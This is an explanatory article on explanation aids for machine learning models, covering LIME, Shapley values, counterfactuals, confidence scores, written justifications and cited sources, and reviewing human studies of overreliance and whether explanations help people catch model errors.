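# Explanation aids for working with machine learning models, and how to detect when they mislead

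## What an explanation aid is and three ways it can fail

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the examples well. The output for a given input is called a prediction, and it might be a label for a photograph, a price for an apartment or the next word of a text. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the parameters about why the model made a particular prediction, so developers often add an explanation aid. This is anything a person sees, beyond the prediction itself, that is meant to convey what the model is doing or why. Examples include a confidence score, a heat map over a photograph, a written reason, and a dashboard of labels for the model's internal parts. Research on such aids is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability".

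A well-known experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows an explanation aid working as intended. The paper introduced LIME, which explains individual predictions by fitting a simple model to the larger model's behaviour near each input. To test LIME on people, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

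Twenty-seven graduate students, all with at least one graduate course in machine learning, then looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled one wolf without snow a husky and one husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of each image that counted towards the label, and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

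The sample was small, as Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge. They also describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Still, the shift was large and in the right direction, since the classifier was bad and the aid succeeded by making people trust it less.

### Some terms

Many models give each prediction a confidence score, which people usually read as a probability. For one photograph in the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration can't be judged from a single prediction. Researchers also talk about calibrating a person's trust. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek,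 2025) uses the phrase for users who trust a model when it is correct and are cautious when it is uncertain or wrong.

A feature attribution is a score for each part of the input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. When a model predicts flu, an attribution might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Other aids start from what happens inside a neural network, a model that passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes an input.

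The remaining terms describe the person. Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Complementary performance means that the person and model together do better than either does alone, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 cases in 100 correctly, a model gets 85, and the doctor with the model gets 83. The model has helped the doctor, but they have not reached complementary performance because the model does better alone.

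### Two jobs

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor treating a patient has to decide whether to accept one prediction, while an engineer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has seen yet.

Accuracy figures alone can mislead an engineer. The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers removed many such words by hand and trained a second version. It scored lower on the original test posts, at 88.6%, but higher on a new collection of websites about the two subjects, at 69.0%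 against 57.3% for the first. Crowd workers with a little knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning could mostly pick the better classifier after seeing explanations from both side by side.

An explanation aid can help someone decide whether to use a model but mislead them about a particular prediction. In the guitar example, the network's top answer was electric guitar, and the explanation pointed to the fretboard, but the guitar was acoustic. Ribeiro and his co-authors write that an explanation like this enhances trust in the network because it shows the network behaving reasonably. That seems fair if the question is whether to use the network at all. But the explanation also gives someone who has to decide whether this guitar is electric a plausible reason to accept the wrong answer.

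Different people usually do the two jobs. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide the field this way. In their account, lay users, customers and patients meet an explanation while the model is in use and need it to be simple. Developers and researchers read explanations mostly during training and need them to describe the model accurately and suggest something to fix. They concede that many applications mix the two. The husky experiment did, since the students used explanations of single predictions to judge the classifier. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, studied how organisations used these tools and found that most deployments served engineers debugging a model, while few served the people affected by its decisions.

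### Three failures

An explanation can describe the model incorrectly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps before and after the experimenters reset all of the model's parameters. The reset erased what the model had learned, so maps that barely changed could hardly have described it.

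People can also misread a true explanation. If a saliency map is bright over part of a chest X-ray, those pixels moved the model's score, but a doctor may think the model found a tumour there. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites work by Xuan and colleagues on how an accurate explanation in a very readable format may lead people to infer things that it does not cover. Biecek and Samek report in *Model Science* that Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists often misinterpreted the output of interpretability tools and grew overconfident in their models.

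Finally, people can understand a true explanation and still do the task no better than they would without it. The clearest case comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of the apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw those numbers, while others saw only the prediction. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Every group saw the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

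People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have improved their estimates. The model also priced two odd apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's workings corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. In a later experiment, the researchers added a line of text that flagged the odd apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared, which fits their guess that the extra detail had kept people from noticing what was strange. The explanation was accurate throughout, because it was the model itself.

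Each failure needs its own test. To find out whether an explanation is true of the model, a tester changes the model or the input and checks that the explanation changes as it should. Asking people whether they find the explanation convincing does not test this. To detect misreading, the tester has to find out what people believe about the model after seeing the explanation, for example by having them predict its output on a new input. To find out whether the aid improves the task, the tester has to have people do the task with and without it, on cases where the tester knows the right answer. Those cases must include some that the model gets wrong, because otherwise the test cannot reveal overreliance.

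A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. The apartment model would have passed any check of truth and people could simulate it, but it still failed at the task. Conversely, a meaningless heat map might improve decisions a little just by making people look at the image for longer.

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing an aid needs. Biecek and Samek (2024) object to reviewers who ask for a user study of every new method. They argue that an explanation only developers will see need not be tested on end users, and that a trial on inexperienced medical students may give a false picture of an aid meant for radiologists. They are right that an aid should be tested on the people it is meant for. But developers are users too, and Kaur's data scientists were exactly the people such tools are made for, so an aid still needs a study with its intended users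 as participants.

### Why an explanation is hard to check

In the husky experiment, the researchers knew the true explanation because they had planted it. Normally nobody knows what caused a model's output, and anyone who did would have little need for the aid.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, meaning true of the model whether or not they convince anyone, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This test can't be used on large neural networks, which people most want help understanding, because they have no such list of features to compare with. Their paper also warns that if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input in question, LIME's kind of explanation may have no faithful version.

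One common substitute is to ask experts what the explanation ought to be. For tumour detection, a radiologist outlines the tumour, and the saliency map scores well if it overlaps the outline. Biecek and Samek point out that for some problems nobody can construct the reference, that some decisions have several equally valid explanations, and that a mismatch may mean the model is bad while the explanation is good. In the husky example, an expert would have outlined the dog, so a correct explanation highlighting the snow would have scored close to zero, and a false one highlighting the dog's face would have scored well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the word "plausible" for explanations that seem coherent to their audience, whether or not they reflect the model. Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility. The survey adds that explanations written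 in ordinary language lack even that sort of reference.

Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time indicated that regions of its brain were responding to the pictures. The paper collects similar results for neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Feature attribution, methods that label internal features, and even some methods that intervene on the network have all produced reasonable-looking explanations of such networks. Comparing each finding with the same analysis of a randomised network would catch some of these misleading explanations. A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations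 can fit the same network equally well, so a good fit does not show which one to believe.

Fluent text makes the problem harder to notice. A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this closeness is the wrong check for an explanation, because a description can carry enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but the training procedure supports it. The reward does not require readable English. Readability comes from an initial round of training on summaries written by a language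 model and from a penalty for drifting away from that style, so a false description would read as smoothly as a true one.

### The demand for falsifiable explanations

If nobody can compare an explanation with the truth, the next best thing is to use it to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. Leavitt and Morcos made an early case for this in 2020, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim has to be open to refutation. They argued that interpretability research relied too much on intuition. A vivid picture, they wrote, can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it represents the model faithfully, and they advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

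They show what they want by improving one hypothesis in stages. It concerns neurons (the single units of a network) that respond to one feature of the input, such as curves. The first version claims that these neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, and no experiment could count against that. The second predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but would also be true of many networks that don't use them. The third predicts that accuracy will fall if an experimenter switches the neurons off. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and where. Switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A rival hypothesis, that the feature is spread over many neurons, predicts a different result.

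An explanation of a single output can also be made specific enough to test. "The classifier looks at the background" is too vague to test, but "it called this husky a wolf because of the snow" implies that the classifier would label the same dog on grass a husky, which anyone can check by editing the photo.

For a large language model, Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their trace of the model's internal features suggested that it passed through "Texas" on the way to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". There would have been no reason to expect that answer if the explanation had been wrong. The method takes a great deal of human work for each prompt, and one weakness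 is that the features came from a substitute network, trained to imitate the original in a form that people can read.

Explanations that pass this kind of test remain uncommon. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts Leavitt and Morcos's demand and adds that a finding should be reproducible and should predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. The paper rates four families of methods against these standards and finds that none meets all of them. The ratings are judgements made in a position paper, and several are "maybe". Attention maps, which show how much weight a language model gives to each word it has read, are rated "no" on every standard.

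## Choosing what to show a person who must judge one prediction

A loan officer reviewing one application mostly wants to know whether the model's answer is right. Unlike someone testing an explanation, the officer usually can't change the input and run the model again. Developers commonly choose from six aids to show such a person, only some of which help check the answer. The six are a confidence score, a feature attribution, similar past cases, a counterfactual (a change to the input that would have changed the output), a written reason, and a cited source.

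### Confidence scores

In a typical neural classifier, the last layer gives each label a raw score. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default" become 0.88 and 0.12. This arithmetic doesn't ensure that the numbers match how often the model is right, so careful developers compare them with the outcomes of cases held back from training and rescale them if they don't match.

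A confidence score helps the loan officer decide which answers to check, since a 0.55 deserves more time than a 0.99, but it gives no way to check them. Even this use works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and models can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training examples. Scores can also be calibrated across all applicants and still be far too high for a small group, because errors for different groups cancel out.

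Other aids should be compared with simpler displays, such as the model's accuracy or confidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) reviewed experiments in which a model advised a person. Most found that explanations improved complementary performance no more than these simpler displays did.

### Feature attribution: LIME and Shapley values

LIME, the method that exposed the snow in the husky experiment, gets its scores by disturbing the input and watching the output. For a photograph it works like this:

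1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. (For a text, the parts are words.)
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output for the label in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to the results, with one coefficient per patch and only a few patches allowed.
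6. It highlights the patches with the largest coefficients.

The formula in step 5 is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is grey. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise the sum, over all the copies, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's output for a copy and π(z) is the copy's weight from step 4.

Highlights can show that the model used something it should not have. Fok and Weld describe a lung cancer classifier whose highlights fall on a mark outside the lung, which ought to worry any doctor. But the developer chooses how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and a different choice can give a different explanation. Two runs can also disagree, because the copies are random. A half-grey photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour on it may be weak evidence of how it behaves on real photographs.

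Scoring each part of the input separately also hides how the parts combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where highlighting single words such as "Rodney" cannot show the link between the name in the claim and the same name in the evidence.

Shapley values deal with combinations by averaging over them. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, with features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when it is revealed, over all possible orders. For feature i out of n, that is

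φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when given only those features. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Take a loan model that outputs 0.3 when it knows nothing about the applicant, 0.5 when it knows only income, 0.2 when it knows only debt, and 0.6 when it knows both. With two features there are only two orders:

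| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 |
| Debt, then income | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

Income gets 0.3 and debt gets 0. The values always add up to the difference between the output when all inputs are known and the output when none are, here 0.6 − 0.3, so they look like a complete account of the output.

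But the model does use debt. Removing debt lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.5, which turns an approval into a refusal if the bank lends to anyone above 0.55. Debt scores 0 only because adding it lowers the output when no other feature is present and raises it by the same amount when income is already present. A loan officer who took the 0 to mean that debt made no difference would be wrong, and a theorem about attributions shows that this kind of problem extends beyond small examples.

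Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the outputs. The choice of applicants can change every score. The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature, and twenty features have more than a million sets. Tools therefore usually estimate the scores from a sample or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

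### Similar cases and counterfactuals

To find similar past cases, the software represents each case as a list of numbers, often an activation from the model, and looks up the cases closest to the new one. The loan officer sees these applicants and what happened to their loans. Unlike a heat map, these cases provide information about the world, and the officer can judge whether the past applicants really resemble the new one.

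However, cases that are close in the model's numbers may not resemble each other in any way that matters to a person, and the choice of neighbours can bias the officer's judgment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes the nearest case with the same predicted label from the nearest case with a different one. If the officer sees only neighbours with the same label, they will all seem to support the prediction. Showing the nearest case of each kind at least makes the officer compare the two.

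A counterfactual explanation might read "the loan would be granted if your income were £4,000 higher". The software searches for the smallest change to the input that moves the output across the decision threshold. Unlike most explanations, this is an exact claim about the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it by submitting the altered application. It may also be the most useful aid for the applicant, who wants to know what to do next.

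A counterfactual is less useful to the officer, because it shows where the model's cutoff is but not whether the cutoff is in the right place. Many different changes might be enough to alter the decision, and which one counts as smallest depends on how the software compares, say, £1,000 of income with a year of employment. Applicants may also mistake a counterfactual for sound advice. For example, moving to a better-paid job would raise an applicant's income but reset their time with their current employer, which the model may count against them.

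### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person with a single decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. In their central example, a model predicts whether a maze has a way through and draws a path as its explanation. Following a drawn path is much quicker than finding one, so the person can accept the answer when the path is good and work on the maze themselves only when the path runs through a wall.

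A little arithmetic shows why this is so valuable. Suppose the model is right with probability m, the person alone is right with probability p, and the person can always tell when the model is right. If the person solves the remaining cases unaided, and those are no harder than the rest, the two together are right with probability

m + (1 − m) × p

This is higher than both m and p unless one of them is 0% or 100%. In an example from the paper, the model is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone still rises to 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate rises to 55%. Even a model that is usually wrong does no harm if people can check its predictions effortlessly and with certainty.

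Most explanations do not let a person check whether a prediction is correct. Whether one does depends on the task as well as the type of aid. For example, highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that answers a factual question usually settles the answer, but highlighting the words that made a model call a review positive does not settle whether the review is positive, even though the two displays look the same.

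Fok and Weld describe two common ways that explanations of a model's reasoning fail. The model may be wrong for a believable reason, so the person doesn't notice the mistake. Or it may be right for a bad reason, so the person rejects a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. They conclude that for one isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a path drawn through a maze afterward, by a method unrelated to how the model reached its answer, would still let someone check that answer.

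They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people with explanations did better than either people alone or the model alone. Two of these involved trivia or questions answered from Wikipedia, one involved mazes, and two involved multiple-choice tests with an interactive model. In three more, people with explanations also did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence. In the other 21, people with explanations did not do better than both people alone and the model alone.

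This fits the results well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were in, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They do make one prediction, about a task in which people must say which of three exits has the shortest route through a maze. They expect that drawing the route to the model's chosen exit will not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits will.

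Some answers can't be verified when the person has to decide. Two loan applications may be identical, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the model's advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy, treating reliance as appropriate whenever the model can be expected to do better than the person. That seems right for loans, but the evaluator then needs good estimates of how well the person and the model each perform on similar cases.

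### Written reasons

A language model generates a reason the same way it generates an answer, one piece of text at a time, with each piece based on the text before it. If the answer comes first, the model then generates an argument for that answer, and the argument may read just as well when the answer is wrong. A reader can still check the steps of a calculation and any facts they know.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this. They call it error verifiability, meaning how well a reader who sees the model's justification can tell whether the answer is right. A rater first judges the answer without the justification, and a rater then judges it with the justification. The measure is the average accuracy of the second judgement over four groups of answers:

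- right answers that the first judgement accepted
- right answers that it rejected
- wrong answers that it rejected
- wrong answers that it accepted

The measure counts each group equally, so a rater can't score well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only 0.5 on this measure, the average of two groups at 1 and two at 0.

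The researchers tried the task on 19 undergraduates, using answers to 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with justifications and 83.6% without, so the justifications did not help people who could already do the maths. For language models acting as raters with no room to reason for themselves, justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. With suitable settings, these raters agreed moderately well with the students (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers used three of them for the remaining work. The main results therefore describe what convinces language models, and the comparison with people covered only maths.

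Across seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, the more accurate ones tended to score worse. On grade-school word problems, the small model OLMo2-7B was 75% accurate and scored 0.76, while DeepSeek-V3 was 96% accurate and scored 0.57. The whole gap came from wrong answers. After reading the justifications, raters caught 47% of the OLMo2-7B errors that had fooled them at first, but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's. Of the wrong answers they had already spotted, they still rejected 72% of OLMo2-7B's and only 26% of DeepSeek-V3's. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which had the best score on competition maths despite being 90% accurate. Strong models also make few mistakes, probably on harder questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions rather than from how the justifications are written.

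Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through their training and describe error verifiability as stagnant, although the finished model scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than the raw one in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions). Most of the gain came from raters accepting right answers more readily. When raters had already spotted a wrong answer, they were more likely to change their minds after reading the finished model's justification than the raw model's, again in all eight comparisons. Training seems to have made the justifications more convincing without making errors easier to see.

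Changing the presentation did not fix this. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the score on the word problems for all three models tested. The researchers also reworded each model's least confident answers to sound unsure. If low confidence identified the errors, hedging only some answers should have worked better than hedging all or none. It usually didn't, and the gains were typically below 0.02.

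Adding information did help. For maths, a second model compared the justification with other answers to the same question and rewrote it to expose disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. This method gave no consistent gain on factual questions. Scores on those rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim and the rewritten text included notes beside the doubtful ones. However, the reader then relies on the checker, and a developer who has a stronger model available to check every claim might reasonably consider having it answer the questions instead.

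### Cited sources and retrieved passages

A source lets the reader check a model's answer against something outside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first had people think aloud while reading a language model's responses. Explanations, inconsistencies within explanations, and sources all affected how much people relied on the answers. The researchers then ran an experiment in which people saw right and wrong answers to questions with objective answers, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

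Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies could also reduce overreliance, presumably because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. If so, developers who polish the text may remove one of the few clues that a non-expert can use.

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) add that people in this experiment rated answers with explanations more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions about them. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

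Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support by asking 162 members of the public to mark 15 answers as correct or incorrect. A language model had extracted the answers, such as a study's location or main finding, from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had asked the model for plausible errors, so on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 participants had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula that favours passages sharing rare words with the query. The last group had an explanation written by a language model.

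| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and someone looking only at speed and accuracy might choose the written explanation. But accepting every answer would have been 70% accurate, and the group with explanations came much closer to doing that. Irons and colleagues plot how often people detected wrong answers but don't print the numbers. The averages in the table and the 30% error rate imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the passages and only 41% with the explanation. They accepted about 91%, 84% and 98% of the right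 answers, respectively. The passages therefore had a drawback too, since people rejected more right answers, perhaps when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

Explanations did harm mainly when the answer summarised or listed several things. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts. People shown explanations reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but they trusted the explanation itself no more than the others trusted the article or the passages.

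The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers instructed the model to justify the answer, but told participants that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. Some explanations still included objections to a wrong answer. Explanations that gave arguments for and against the answer might have done less damage, and people whose work depended on the data might have been more careful.

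Citations can also mislead. A model may invent a citation or cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, and a reader who doesn't open it is reassured without having checked anything. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make checking easier. It splits an answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the source papers, and flags unsupported claims and points that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used both this system and an ordinary display of citations while editing text written by a language model.

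Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they did not rely on it any less. The study measured reliance by how many characters they changed in the text, which is crude because deleting one false word may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Even so, the result suggests that providing evidence is not enough when people are short of time and checking is still tedious.

### Estimating the most an explanation could add

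Trials like these are expensive, so it would help to know beforehand whether there is much to gain. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the gain by calculating how well an ideal user could do.

They first describe the task as a decision. There is a fact that the user can't see, a choice of actions, and a payoff for each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy earns 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not ordering one earns ε, which they set to 0.5. The ideal user knows exactly how often each fact goes with each piece of information, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The average payoff from having information V is

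R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where u(a, s) is the payoff for action a when the hidden fact is s. The baseline, R(∅), is what the ideal user earns by taking the same best action every time without looking at the case. If X is everything in the input, the most that better use of the input could add is R(X) − R(∅).

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for everyone earns 0.4 on average and ordering none earns 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. If the scans separated the sick from the healthy perfectly, the ideal user would earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the limit would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Using real hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline.

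This calculation leaves out the explanation because software computes it from the input and the prediction, so an ideal user who has both learns nothing more from it. Explanations can help only because real people don't get everything out of the input. The limit is therefore most useful when it is low, because then there is little point in running the trial. A high limit is much less informative, since no doctor knows the statistics of the whole population and real doctors may not reach it.

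The same method can compare particular explanations. One calculation gives the ideal user only the explanation. Another estimates how much the explanation would add to the information already reflected in decisions people made without it. In the X-ray example, similar cases shown alone helped the ideal user more than LIME or SHAP scores did, though all of them fell well short of the limit. When every image or text is unique, the ideal user could memorise the right answers, so the researchers group similar images or texts and check the result on held-out data.

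Guo and colleagues applied this to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so there was plenty of room for improvement. LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heat maps that highlighted random words by 7. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and the measured effects ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted these small effects, which is plausible, but they did the analysis after the experiments' results were known.

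They also disagree with Fok and Weld, arguing that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify the answer, for instance by showing people that the model is unreliable in this case and that they should use their own knowledge. The fake-review heat maps seem to be an example, since they improved accuracy without giving people a way to verify the answer.

Part of this disagreement comes from using different standards. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over doing the task without the explanation, while Fok and Weld ask whether a person and model together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld list the fake-review experiment among those where the model was much better than the people. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge. The random heat maps fit that explanation, although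 they may also have made people read more closely.

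## Deciding when to show the aid and how much effort to ask for

An explanation that would expose a wrong prediction only helps people who look at it closely. Looking closely takes time, accepting the prediction takes almost none, and most predictions are right. So developers must consider whether people have enough reason to check, as well as what to show them.

### When a check is worth making

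Suppose a worker reviews the outputs of a model that is wrong in 10% of cases. Checking catches 60% of the errors, and each caught error saves $2, so checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $2 = $0.12 per case. If the worker's time costs $20 an hour, a 30-second check costs about $0.17 and loses money, while a 10-second check costs about $0.06 and saves money. The break-even point is about 22 seconds.

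More generally, checking pays when

e × c × v > w × t

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of errors that a check catches, v is the value of catching one, w is the cost of the worker's time per second, and t is the length of the check in seconds. An explanation aid can help by raising c or lowering t. A more accurate model lowers e, which makes checking harder to justify. At an error rate of 2%, the same check saves only $0.024 per case, so even 10 seconds is too long unless errors are more expensive.

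This calculation leaves out false alarms. If checking also leads the worker to reject 5% of the correct outputs, and each of those mistakes costs $2, the loss is 0.90 × 0.05 × $2 = $0.09 per case. The gain falls to $0.03, which is less than the cost of the 10-second check.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people make a rough version of this calculation, perhaps unconsciously. People can engage with the task, by doing it alone or checking the model's answer, or they can rely on the model. They choose whichever seems to offer more for the effort. On this view, overreliance is partly a strategic decision, not just a result of bias or too much trust.

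The account could also explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In those experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task. For example, assessing the model's written reason for its answer to a reading comprehension question may take as much effort as reading the passage.

### Five maze experiments

To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a path drawn from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

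The first experiment (340 people) varied the size of the maze and whether people saw the path. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Showing it made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would help on medium ones. On hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

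The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by giving another 170 people the path in words ("left, up, right"). The researchers compared them with the 170 who had seen it drawn. People given the written path showed more overreliance in both medium and hard mazes, and did about as badly as people with no explanation.

The third made errors more obvious. For 16 new participants, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group was tiny, and few developers could copy the design, because software that can detect the model's error could usually withhold the answer instead.

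In the fourth experiment (114 people, hard mazes only), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Because about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong, perfect checking would add at most about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the usual pay for these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, a person would earn those amounts in 30 seconds and less than one second, respectively.

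In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with just the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower payment to find the amount at which each person was indifferent between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

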